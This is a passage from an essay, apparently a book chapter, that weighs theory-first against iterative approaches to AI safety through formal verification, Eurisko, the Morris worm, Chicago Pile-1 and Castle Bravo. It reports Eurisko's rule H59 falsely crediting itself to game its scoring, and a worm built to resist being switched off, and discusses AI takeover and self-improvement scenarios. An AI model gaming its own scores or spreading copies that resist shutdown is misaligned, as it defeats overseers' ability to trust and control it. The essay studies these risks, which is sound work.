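The original proof also assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code were correct, and that the hardware behaved as described. Later work removed the compiler assumption for some processors by proving that the compiled kernel matches the C code. Researchers have also verified a realistic C compiler, CompCert, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists among the early successes of formal verification.

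The hardware assumption is harder to remove. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that can let one program work out another's secret data from differences in timing. The seL4 proof was still valid, but it did not model these timing effects, so it could not rule out such leaks. The proof also does not cover programs that run on the kernel or show that the specification describes what users want.

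### Cheaper proofs in 2026

Until recently, few projects had the resources to do this. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with Theorem, a verification company.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. The researchers turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program, and Claude wrote a proof, which a small, trusted program in the proof assistant Rocq then checked. The proofs cover 239 starting points in the libraries and show that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash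 Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The work took a few weeks, and the proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

That is 900 times as many lines as the seL4 proof, but Claude proved a weaker property. The seL4 team proved that their kernel does what its specification describes, whereas Claude's proofs only rule out crashes, and most of a library's behaviour could be wrong without causing one. Claude's proofs also apply only to single-threaded programs for one family of processors, RISC-V, and they rely on a simplified model of Linux. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports progress on a more common but more complicated processor family. The two companies used AI models and human experts to verify the behaviour of a complete compiled program running on Linux.

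Attempting a proof can also reveal faults that tests miss. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several that Claude found, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary tests would be very unlikely to try that combination. Claude repaired faults it found and proved the repaired versions correct, making proof part of iterative design in this case.

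The division of labour is useful because nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. This could ease the human review bottleneck when developers hand research over to AI.

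But the checker does not test whether the specification is the right one. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article, that someone must first define how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. Even if AI also writes the specifications, people will still have to read them.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) gives some idea of how much a missing specification matters. It examines logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule that its developers may never have written down. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude's informal correctness proofs found eight of 21 known bugs when Claude had to work out the rule from the code, and all 21 when researchers supplied the rule.

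Newer models are better at working out unwritten rules. Using a different method, code review, and given no rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this gain may come from memory, since later models recognised many of the older bugs. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five. The improvement therefore seems real, but a model can guess what a programmer intended only if the code gives evidence of it.

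### Why no proof yet covers a network's aims

Training sets the numbers inside a neural network, so someone could prove that the network's arithmetic is correct without learning anything about the goals those numbers produce.

FlashProve, which Anthropic and academic collaborators released in November 2026, shows the difference. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes how it produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. It works on a model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), but takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally. Such a proof could assure a safety tester that people are using the model that passed the test, but it would be equally valid if the reply were a lie. Anthropic also does not promise that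 the paper, the formal protocol and the running code match.

Researchers can prove things about what a neural network does when they can state the requirement exactly. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, for example that a network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons, and its inputs were quantities such as distance and speed. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained tiny versions of the networks behind language models to pick the largest of a few numbers, and proved minimum accuracies for them. They found that understanding how a network worked helped them write shorter proofs, which supports the view that understanding should come first.

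"Has no wish to deceive its users" is a different sort of requirement, because nobody knows how to express it as a condition on a network's parameters, and a condition on its outputs would have to define deception in every situation the system might meet. Larger computers would not solve this, because there is no precise statement for them to prove.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a way round the problem. Developers would combine a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines what must not happen; and a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This does not require a proof that the system has good aims. The guarantee can be a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance. The world model can leave things out,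 but it should cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many possible outcomes.

The October project resembled a small version of this scheme. Its world model was a description of a RISC-V processor and Linux, its specification was that programs don't crash, and its verifier was Rocq. The validity of the proofs did not depend on Claude's aims. If developers could arrange more work this way, they could use AI systems they did not trust.

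Critics doubt that the scheme can extend much beyond software. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson shares Goertzel's doubt about applying proofs to the physical world. He adds that the most worrying threats from AI involve systems too complex to model accurately. A guarantee against an AI-designed virus, for instance, would need a far better model of human biology than any that exists. Supporters can reply that a rough model is enough if it overestimates the danger, but if it overestimates by too much, almost everything would be ruled out as unsafe.

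Making proofs easier to produce weakens one practical objection, that verification takes too many years of expert work. It helps much less with getting the world model right. Ariane 5's engineers got theirs wrong even though they already knew the rocket's planned path. Easier proofs also don't cover most of the work of building a more capable AI, because nobody can yet write down the requirements a safe successor would have to meet.

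## Two programs that surprised their authors: Eurisko and the Morris worm

Unlike Ariane 5's software, which stayed the same throughout its flight, some programs change or multiply as they run. These are closer to the AI systems people worry about, and two examples from the 1980s are well documented. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote Eurisko to improve its own methods, but its progress stalled. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a program that was supposed to spread between computers without disturbing them, but within hours it was crashing machines across the United States.

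### How Eurisko changed its own rules

Lenat's earlier program, AM, looked for new ideas in mathematics. It began with about 100 simple concepts and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing what to try and judging whether the results were interesting. Haase (1987) recalls in *Discovery Systems* that AM seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but no automated super-mathematicians followed. AM kept opening new fields in which its old heuristics were poor guides. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute AM's limits to its inability to discover better heuristics.

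Eurisko was Lenat's attempt to remove this limit by applying heuristics to heuristics. His 1983 paper *EURISKO* explains that the program stored every concept as a record with labelled slots, one of which held a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000. The Worth of the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, started at 500 and fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to it.

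A heuristic was a record of the same kind, so one heuristic could examine, alter or replace another. In one run, one rule was to generalise anything that had often succeeded, and this applied to a much-used heuristic called H12. A second rule made H12 more general by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. Eurisko then considered the new version much more often, but it was relevant no more often than the old one. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against changing AND to OR in a heuristic's conditions. It tested these rules, recorded how well they worked and kept two, so the program was doing part of the developer's job in iterative design.

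### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game. Each player in the game's *Trillion Credit Squadron* tournament spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of warships, following more than 100 pages of rules. A ship had about 50 adjustable features and a fleet could have up to 100 different ships, so nobody could check every design.

Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game and a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. The alterations were random at first, but the new rules later guided them towards more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour.

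Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of them and 5 of the opponent's 20. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had 1. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody involved had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and a very different fleet, fast and unarmoured, won in 1982.

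Some of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. The game's designers would have called this reward hacking, but Lenat was happy with it because he wanted to win the tournament.

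Lenat supervised Eurisko throughout its roughly 1,300 hours of running. After every 12 hours or so, he went through the results, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. Eurisko produced all the unusual designs, but Lenat credited about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to the program, and wrote that neither could have won alone. The victories therefore show that self-modification can be useful under supervision, but they are much weaker evidence of what Eurisko could have done without him.

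Retellings have also exaggerated the story. According to LessWrong's page on Eurisko, the organisers threatened to cancel the tournament if Lenat entered a third time, and he agreed not to. But in a paper he submitted a month after the second win, Lenat wrote that he was looking forward to the next tournament.

### The rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat was excited but could not see what made it so good. He watched it closely and found that whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so the scoring system gave it credit for work it had not done.

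This was reward hacking within a program's own scoring system. Lenat found it hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules could change any of its code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not alter it. H59 was easy to notice because its score was high. A rule that took credit for only a few discoveries might have lasted much longer.

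Other faults corrected themselves or did only local damage. Eurisko once wrote a heuristic that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, and it happened to delete that one early. It also found a way to overwrite basic data in Lisp, the language it was written in, which broke the system it was running on. Whenever it changed the code that controlled its own operation, it introduced a bug. At worst, these failures meant that Lenat had to restart or repair his program.

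### Why Eurisko stalled

Lenat gave two explanations at different times. In 1983 he emphasised how the program stored its heuristics. When he first let them modify one another, the results were terrible "time after time". Each heuristic was a long piece of code, and almost any change to such code breaks it. Over six years he divided the heuristics into smaller and smaller slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Changes then made sense much more often.

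That helped, but it did not produce steadily accelerating progress. In mathematics, Eurisko evaluated about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting. Only 11 of these were valuable new heuristics, and none was both powerful and specific to the fields it was working in.

By 1987 Lenat thought the main problem was how little knowledge the program started with. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which he wrote with Edward Feigenbaum, compares AM and Eurisko to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the trees to start a larger blaze. A learner fits new facts to things it already knows, so one that knows very little learns slowly. Lenat concluded that people would have to write down about a million pieces of common knowledge before a program could learn quickly by itself. He started a project called Cyc to do this, and estimated that it would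 take 200 person-years of work over a decade.

Lenat came up with both explanations afterward, and the second also justified his new project. Still, lack of knowledge is a plausible explanation, because people had to enter new concepts by hand for every subject Eurisko worked on. Outsiders may now be able to check some of Lenat's account, since *Found*, a post on a retrocomputing forum, reports that AM's source code, and possibly Eurisko's, has turned up in public archives.

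If that explanation is right, Eurisko's failure is little reassurance about current AI. Language models have since learned from text the starting knowledge that Lenat believed machines could not get by learning. AI systems that help build their successors therefore start with much of the knowledge Eurisko lacked.

### Was running Eurisko a gamble?

Yudkowsky argues that Lenat took a gamble by running Eurisko, because he could not have known in advance that it would stall. On this view, the harmless outcome does not show that the decision was safe.

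Lenat's writings support the claim that he did not know. He had expected computing time to be the limit, and he called the actual limit surprising. He also thought that surprise was the purpose of such experiments. He advised putting ideas about intelligence into programs, running them and learning from what happened, and he thought that a program that could not surprise its author taught nothing. He dismissed the success of PUP5, one of his earlier programs, because it could produce only the result he had built it for. This is a strong version of the engineering-first position, and it values the same surprise that worries Yudkowsky.

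But not knowing where a process will stop is a poor reason to think it might take over the world. Lenat had years of evidence that Eurisko's changes to its own rules usually made them worse. He also knew that it could not start on a new subject until someone typed in the concepts. Neither fact proved a takeoff impossible, but together they made one very unlikely, and he could know both without a theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for a program that can collect its own knowledge and already makes useful changes to itself.

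In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI self-improvement with the economist Robin Hanson. Their blog posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements secret, and eventually take over most of the world's industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work. Tools often improve one another, he wrote, but the bursts of progress usually end quickly, and at most three in human history have greatly changed the growth of the world economy.

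Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team had an enormous head start and was deliberately using its tools to improve its tools. Yet it never became extraordinarily productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought even seeing modern software on a visit to the future would not have helped the team much. Useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and no single team can produce them all.

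Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. He thought the important factor was how quickly the output of one round becomes an input to the next. Better software helped Engelbart's engineers work but did not give them better brains, whereas an AI that rewrote itself would change the system that does the thinking. Hanson did not see why AIs would gain more from their earlier successes than human teams with good tools do.

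Eurisko is an awkward case for Yudkowsky because it stalled even though its new heuristics went straight back into the program that had written them. Such a direct loop is therefore not enough; the changes also have to be good. Eurisko fits Hanson's account better, since it was largely one person's project and had too little of the knowledge that large communities build up. Hanson sympathised with Lenat's conclusion and called one of his posts in the debate "I Heart Cyc".

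Hanson's argument is mainly about whether one team could get far ahead of the others. He expected information to leak between competitors, so they would copy the leader and stay fairly close. That would make a takeover by one small project less likely, but it would not necessarily slow the field as a whole. If many companies improved their AI systems at the same time, people could still have too little time to respond.

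### How the Morris worm got out of hand

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Morris wrote his in October 1988, at 22, to show that computer networks were poorly protected. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in the case against him, he intended the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed.

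Morris knew that many copies on one computer would slow it down, so each new copy checked for an existing one. He also worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely report that they already had a copy, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. He expected the extra copies to disappear when people shut the computers down, which they typically did every week or two.

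Morris released the worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) gives a timeline drawn from the logs and messages of the people who fought it. By nine, the worm had crossed the country to Stanford. At about ten, programmers at Berkeley noticed it because a machine was unusually busy. Shortly before midnight it reached the University of Utah, where repeated infections soon raised one machine's load to about ten times the normal level for that hour. Princeton's main computer crashed at 12.21 a.m.

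The mistake made the worm easier to find. If Morris had estimated the number of repeat visits correctly, the worm might have gone unnoticed on thousands of computers for much longer.

The Morris worm infected thousands of computers, but the evidence doesn't allow a more precise count. *Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), a report by the US government's audit office, gives a figure of "up to 6,000" but describes it only as reported. The internet then had just over 60,000 computers, so the figure is a suspiciously round 10%. The internet was made up of more than 500 separate networks with nobody in charge of the whole, which would have made an accurate count difficult.

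### What a calculation would have shown

If one in seven repeat visits leaves a copy, 70 repeat visits to a single machine leave about 10 copies. Spafford's account differs slightly from the court's. He writes that each new copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check and staying indefinitely. The average is the same, but the number would vary by chance, usually between 7 and 13.

Morris underestimated how often the worm would visit a machine. One machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempted infections from Cornell between midnight and 7.30 a.m. If every attempt had reached the machine, about 32 copies would have remained on it by the end of that period. Many attempts failed, so this is an upper estimate, but the design relied on a shutdown every week or two and could not tolerate nearly that many.

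Morris could have found the danger without knowing the real number. Suppose a persistent copy survives for a week before someone shuts the computer down. If it makes seven successful repeat visits to other computers in that time, it will leave one other persistent copy on average, so one visit a day is enough for each copy to replace itself. Physicists use the same test for neutrons in a chain reaction. At two visits a day, the number of persistent copies doubles each week, and at ten it grows tenfold. A program that tries to reach every computer it can find will make more than one visit a day.

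The calculation also shows that a larger number than seven would not have reliably fixed the problem. With one in 70, a copy would replace itself at ten visits a day, which is still slow for a computer. Morris needed a limit that did not depend on guessing the number of visits, such as a date after which every copy would stop.

A small trial would probably have revealed the problem too. He could have connected a few computers to each other but not to the internet, started the worm and counted the copies. The trial would have had to run for a day or more. A one-hour test could have missed the problem, because each copy kept a list of computers it had already infected and cleared the list only after 12 hours.

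Researchers at Xerox had already experimented with worms that did useful work, and published an account in 1982. One of their worms malfunctioned overnight and crashed many machines, but they had built in a way to tell every copy to stop. Morris instead made his worm hard to stop. He added the one-in-seven rule, which caused most of the damage, to prevent other people from switching the worm off.

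### Stopping it

The worm disrupted the network that people needed to fix the problem. When Morris saw what was happening, he called a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous message at 3.34 a.m. explaining how to stop the worm. The network was so overloaded that the message did not get through for more than 24 hours. Some sites disconnected for protection, which also cut them off from the repairs that others were sending out.

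The outbreak was still survivable. Programmers at Berkeley had initial countermeasures within 12 hours, and most sites had removed the worm after two days. It apparently did no permanent damage, although dealing with it cost from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. The limited damage was partly luck, since Hoy and colleagues point out that a few changes to the program could have destroyed data or exposed private information on a large scale.

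Morris was sentenced to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction and ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without permission, not that he meant to cause damage.

### Improving is harder than copying

Eurisko had to discover something useful in each round, which was hard because most changes to a working program make it worse. The worm only had to copy itself. Each copy could spread as well as the one before it, so the effect of a small misjudgement about the number of visits grew with every round. This helps explain why Eurisko, which was designed to improve itself, needed constant help, while the worm, which was designed to stay unnoticed, got out of control in an evening.

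Eurisko and AM are good evidence that a program can modify itself without taking off, but weak evidence that self-improvement will always stall, because one researcher designed both and they had the same lack of knowledge. The worm is good evidence that an author can lose control of a program within hours through an ordinary mistake. It was not a takeoff, since 6,000 copies were no more intelligent than one. An AI system that could copy itself would be dangerous for the same reason as the worm, even if it never learned to improve itself.

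## Nuclear chain reactions: Chicago Pile-1 and Castle Bravo

The Morris worm spread out of control because each persistent copy produced more than one other. Neutrons in uranium multiply by the same rule, but physicists can measure and calculate their multiplication far more precisely. Below a certain threshold a nuclear chain reaction dies out, and above it the reaction keeps growing.

Both sides of the argument about AI can cite Chicago Pile-1. Uranium just below the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction looks harmless, and the physicists who first crossed that threshold did so safely because they understood it, which supports the theory-first side. But they also built about thirty smaller piles beforehand and took measurements at every stage, which supports the engineering-first side.

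### The multiplication factor

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and two or three neutrons. Some neutrons escape, some are absorbed by other materials, and some split more uranium. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. A reaction that starts with *N* fissions will have *N* × *k*<sup>*n*</sup> after *n* generations. With *k* = 0.9, a thousand fissions shrink to about 350 after ten generations and have almost certainly died out after a hundred. With *k* = 1.1, they grow to about 2,600 after ten generations and nearly 14 million after a hundred.

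Uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit, so a pile of uranium always has a few new neutrons. If *k* is below 1, each of them starts a chain totaling 1 + *k* + *k*<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons. The total is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 1,000 when *k* is 0.999. At *k* = 1 the total has no limit, and the pile is critical.

A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so builders can raise *k* by adding more of the same material.

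### How Fermi's team forecast the threshold

In the autumn of 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built Chicago Pile-1 in a squash court under a stadium at the University of Chicago. It was a stack of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide set in a regular pattern. The graphite slowed neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium.

At first nobody knew whether *k* could exceed 1 in such a pile, however large, because impurities absorb neutrons. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), researchers built thirty experimental piles that were too small to become critical. In one type of experiment, they put a neutron source at the bottom of a pile about eight feet wide and ten feet high, and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height. The more slowly it fell, the higher *k* would be in an infinitely large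 pile of the same materials. The estimated *k* was about 1.03 and 1.04 for two versions with uranium oxide, and 1.07 for one with uranium metal. Researchers could then use theory and these measurements to make a prediction about a pile large enough to sustain a reaction.

The prediction was slightly wrong. The team planned a sphere of about 75 layers, but the pile became critical at about the 56th layer. Fermi (1952) concluded in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that the small piles had given values of *k* that were too low by 0.003 or 0.004.

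The team discovered this in time because they kept measuring as they built. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, explains how they used the result. If an infinite pile had a *k* of exactly 1, the foil's activity, *A*, would grow in proportion to the square of the real pile's effective radius, *R*, so *R*<sup>2</sup>/*A* would stay constant. With materials good enough to raise *k* above 1, *A* grows faster and *R*<sup>2</sup>/*A* falls, reaching zero when the pile becomes critical.

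| Layers built | Foil activity, *A* (counts per minute) | *R*<sup>2</sup>/*A* |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the figures for layers 25 and 36 reaches zero at about layer 50, and one through the figures for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero just before layer 56. With 36 layers built, the team could already make a rough forecast that erred on the safe side, and the forecast improved as they got closer. Well before the critical layer, they put strips of neutron-absorbing cadmium into slots in the pile, and took the strips out once a day to check how close the pile was to going critical.

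### 2 December 1942

Workers finished the 57th layer on 1 December. Measurements that evening showed that the pile would sustain a reaction if someone removed the control rods, so the physicists locked the rods in place and waited for Fermi.

The next morning, Fermi told a colleague, George Weil, to pull out the last rod a little at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as it must while *k* is below 1. Fermi predicted each level, and by the Department of Energy's account he was right every time. At 11.35 an automatic safety rod dropped into the pile because the team had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At 3.25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another foot and said that this time the count would keep climbing, which it did.

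Each pull was a small test of the theory, made while the pile was still safe. If the count had levelled off at a level he hadn't predicted, Fermi would have learned that his calculations were wrong before he crossed the threshold. He also had safeguards in case they were wrong above it. Any one of the cadmium strips could stop the reaction. One man stood ready with an axe to cut the rope holding a weighted emergency rod, and three others waited on a platform to flood the pile with a cadmium solution.

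The reaction reached about half a watt before the safety rods went in. Accounts of the rise differ, but it was probably much smaller than in a common version, which has the reaction doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes, an increase of about 16,000 times. Fermi's conversion formula puts the pile's power at about 0.003 watts at layer 54, when it was still below critical. A 16,000-fold rise from there would have ended at nearly 50 watts.

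### Why the rise took minutes

With all the cadmium out, Fermi's pile had a *k* of about 1.0006, so the reaction doubled about every 1,155 generations (ln 2/ln 1.0006). In a graphite pile, a neutron takes about a thousandth of a second to slow down and split another nucleus. If uranium released all its neutrons immediately, the reaction would have doubled every 1.2 seconds and grown by a factor of about four quadrillion in a minute.

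But about 0.65% of the neutrons come out late. The fragments of a split nucleus release them after an average of about 13 seconds. These delayed neutrons, which physicists had discovered in 1939, are rare, but they are so slow that they greatly increase the average time between generations:

0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds

At that rate, 1,155 generations take about 98 seconds, but Fermi reported that the reaction doubled about once a minute. The estimate is a little too long because it uses a simple average of the delays. They range from less than a second to more than a minute, and the slowest neutrons matter less in a growing reaction. Growth is slower closer to the threshold. When one of the control rods was a centimetre past the critical position, the reaction took about four hours to grow substantially.

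The delay controls the pace only while the reaction needs the late neutrons to keep going. At a *k* of about 1.0065, the immediate neutrons can sustain it alone, a condition engineers call prompt criticality. Beyond that point, the reaction grows over thousandths of a second, too fast for anyone to respond by moving a rod. Pesce (2026) notes in *Delayed Neutrons* that, in the standard account of the Chernobyl disaster, the reactor crossed this threshold in its final second.

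*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credits Fermi with understanding the 0.65% margin and not pulling the rod out any further. Fermi did understand the margin, but the pile stayed within it because the team had stopped construction one layer past critical. With no cadmium in the pile at all, the multiplication factor was 1.0006, so even removing the rod completely would not have exceeded the margin.

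*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares a *k* of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006 to show how much difference one more layer could make. If each layer added about 0.0012 to *k*, five more would have taken the pile past prompt criticality with the cadmium out, and the original plan had about 18 more layers than the team built. The error in the small-pile measurements was more than half the size of the margin between criticality and prompt criticality. The team knew from theory that this margin existed and how wide it was, but they had to measure the actual pile to find where it began.

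Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Fermi's experiment could have gone wrong. They imagine an unknown effect that raised *k* from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the number of neutrons grew. The reaction would then have grown by a factor of more than half a million each second, while the safety rods took about two seconds to go in. The pile might have caught fire or melted in the middle of a major city. They add that this would not have destroyed the human species, so the experiment might have been a reasonable wartime risk.

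### Yudkowsky's argument from the pile

Yudkowsky has used the pile as an example since his 2008 debate with Hanson. He wrote that if Fermi had assumed 57 layers would behave much like 56, students in Chicago would have been in danger. The example is a problem for Barak's view that lessons from one model need only carry over to the next. Adding the 57th layer was a small and familiar step, but after it the reaction no longer levelled off.

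Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to the example while debating the speed of takeoff. Christiano had argued that people will have very powerful AI before they have incredibly powerful AI, and AI that is mediocre at improving itself before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed that something slightly weaker usually comes first, but doubted that this would help. He noted that an almost-critical pile did precede the critical one, by "one hour". Earlier nuclear systems also existed, but they produced very little power. He added that a pile with a *k* of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a *k* of 1.001, and that a small improvement in an AI's ability to improve itself might likewise change its behaviour greatly.

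An almost-critical pile does almost nothing useful. At layer 54, Chicago Pile-1 gave off a few thousandths of a watt, and its heat gave no sign that it was close to going critical. Neutron measurements did give warning. The foil's activity rose almost 300-fold between layers 15 and 54, and *R*<sup>2</sup>/*A* was falling towards zero weeks before the pile went critical. The pile therefore shows that a threshold can arrive without any practical effects beforehand, but not that it must arrive without warning.

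Yudkowsky can accept this, because he also says that Fermi predicted the threshold. He claims that nobody can make the same prediction for AI. A commenter on the 2008 post used the example against him, writing that Fermi had trusted a detailed model and that in the debate Hanson was the one making predictions from an established body of theory, while Yudkowsky warned in general terms that such predictions can fail. Another commenter replied that Fermi had a precise mechanism and confirmed it by experiment, whereas Hanson had extrapolated roughly from a few historical events, but added that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model to quantify his own forecast.

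Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. Each generation of neutrons does the same thing as the one before, but an AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so it would have to keep finding new ones. Its equivalent of *k* could fall as the easy improvements ran out, or it could rise because a more capable AI might be better at research. In Fermi's pile, *k* depended on the pile's size and materials, and extra neutrons had almost no effect on it, which made his calculation much easier than any similar one for AI.

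Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warns against a different mistake, which is to treat the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons as an extra reason to expect a sudden jump in AI. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. That jump happened because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between. It had very little to do with how suddenly a single pile becomes critical.

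### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. The historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data (2013), gives the maximum predicted yield as 6 megatons.

Castle Bravo was the first American hydrogen bomb test to use a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, which combines lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Lithium comes in two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, lithium-6 made up 40% of the lithium in the bomb. The designers assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron also breaks lithium-7 apart, producing tritium and another neutron, and a hydrogen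 bomb makes huge numbers of fast neutrons.

The designers' theory was good enough to build a working hydrogen bomb, but it left out an important reaction between fast neutrons and lithium-7. The first full-scale American hydrogen device, tested in 1952, used liquid deuterium and no lithium, so the designers could not have learned about the reaction from that test. Physicists could probably have found it by firing fast neutrons at lithium-7 in a laboratory, but they would have needed a reason to look.

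Fallout from the test spread over 7,000 square miles, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. It reached several inhabited islands within hours, and the military evacuated people only afterwards. The National Security Archive's *It's the 70th anniversary of the Castle Bravo nuclear test* (2024) reports that on Rongelap, about 110 miles from the explosion, the fallout looked like snow, and children played with it while adults carried on working outdoors. The islanders suffered serious and lasting harm to their health. They went home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because the atoll was still contaminated. The fallout also sickened all 23 crew members of the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died.

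According to the National Security Archive, the National Cancer Institute later estimated that American nuclear tests might cause up to 1.6% of all cancers among Marshallese people alive between 1948 and 1970, but 55% among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae. A history published by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US military, calls Bravo the only American nuclear test that promptly harmed civilians.

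The designers learned from the test quickly. Twenty-six days later they exploded another bomb, Romeo, which used cheap natural lithium, more than 90% of it lithium-7, and yielded 11 megatons. This was iterative design working as its supporters say it should, except that the test that revealed the fault had harmed the people of Rongelap, and later tests could not undo that harm.

Bravo is also a problem for the argument that theory should come first. Its designers were among the best physicists in the world, working on a system that obeyed known laws, and they still misjudged how lithium-7 would behave. Requiring a theory before a dangerous test offers little protection if nobody can tell that the theory is incomplete. Fermi could check his calculations against a pile that was still below the threshold, but the Bravo team could not test their assumption about lithium-7 by setting off the bomb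 at one-tenth strength.

### The calculation about the atmosphere

Physicists on the wartime bomb project had faced a similar problem with much higher stakes. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released could make the surrounding air fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. The physicists could not test this safely, or try again if a test ignited the atmosphere.

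Hans Bethe, who led theoretical work on the bomb, soon concluded that it could not ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller gave a detailed argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report dated 1946. They compared how fast hot nitrogen would produce energy with how fast it would lose energy as radiation, and found that the losses were larger at every temperature. The burning would therefore die out, much as a chain reaction does when *k* is below 1. They acknowledged that the argument was complicated and had little experimental support, and recommended further work.

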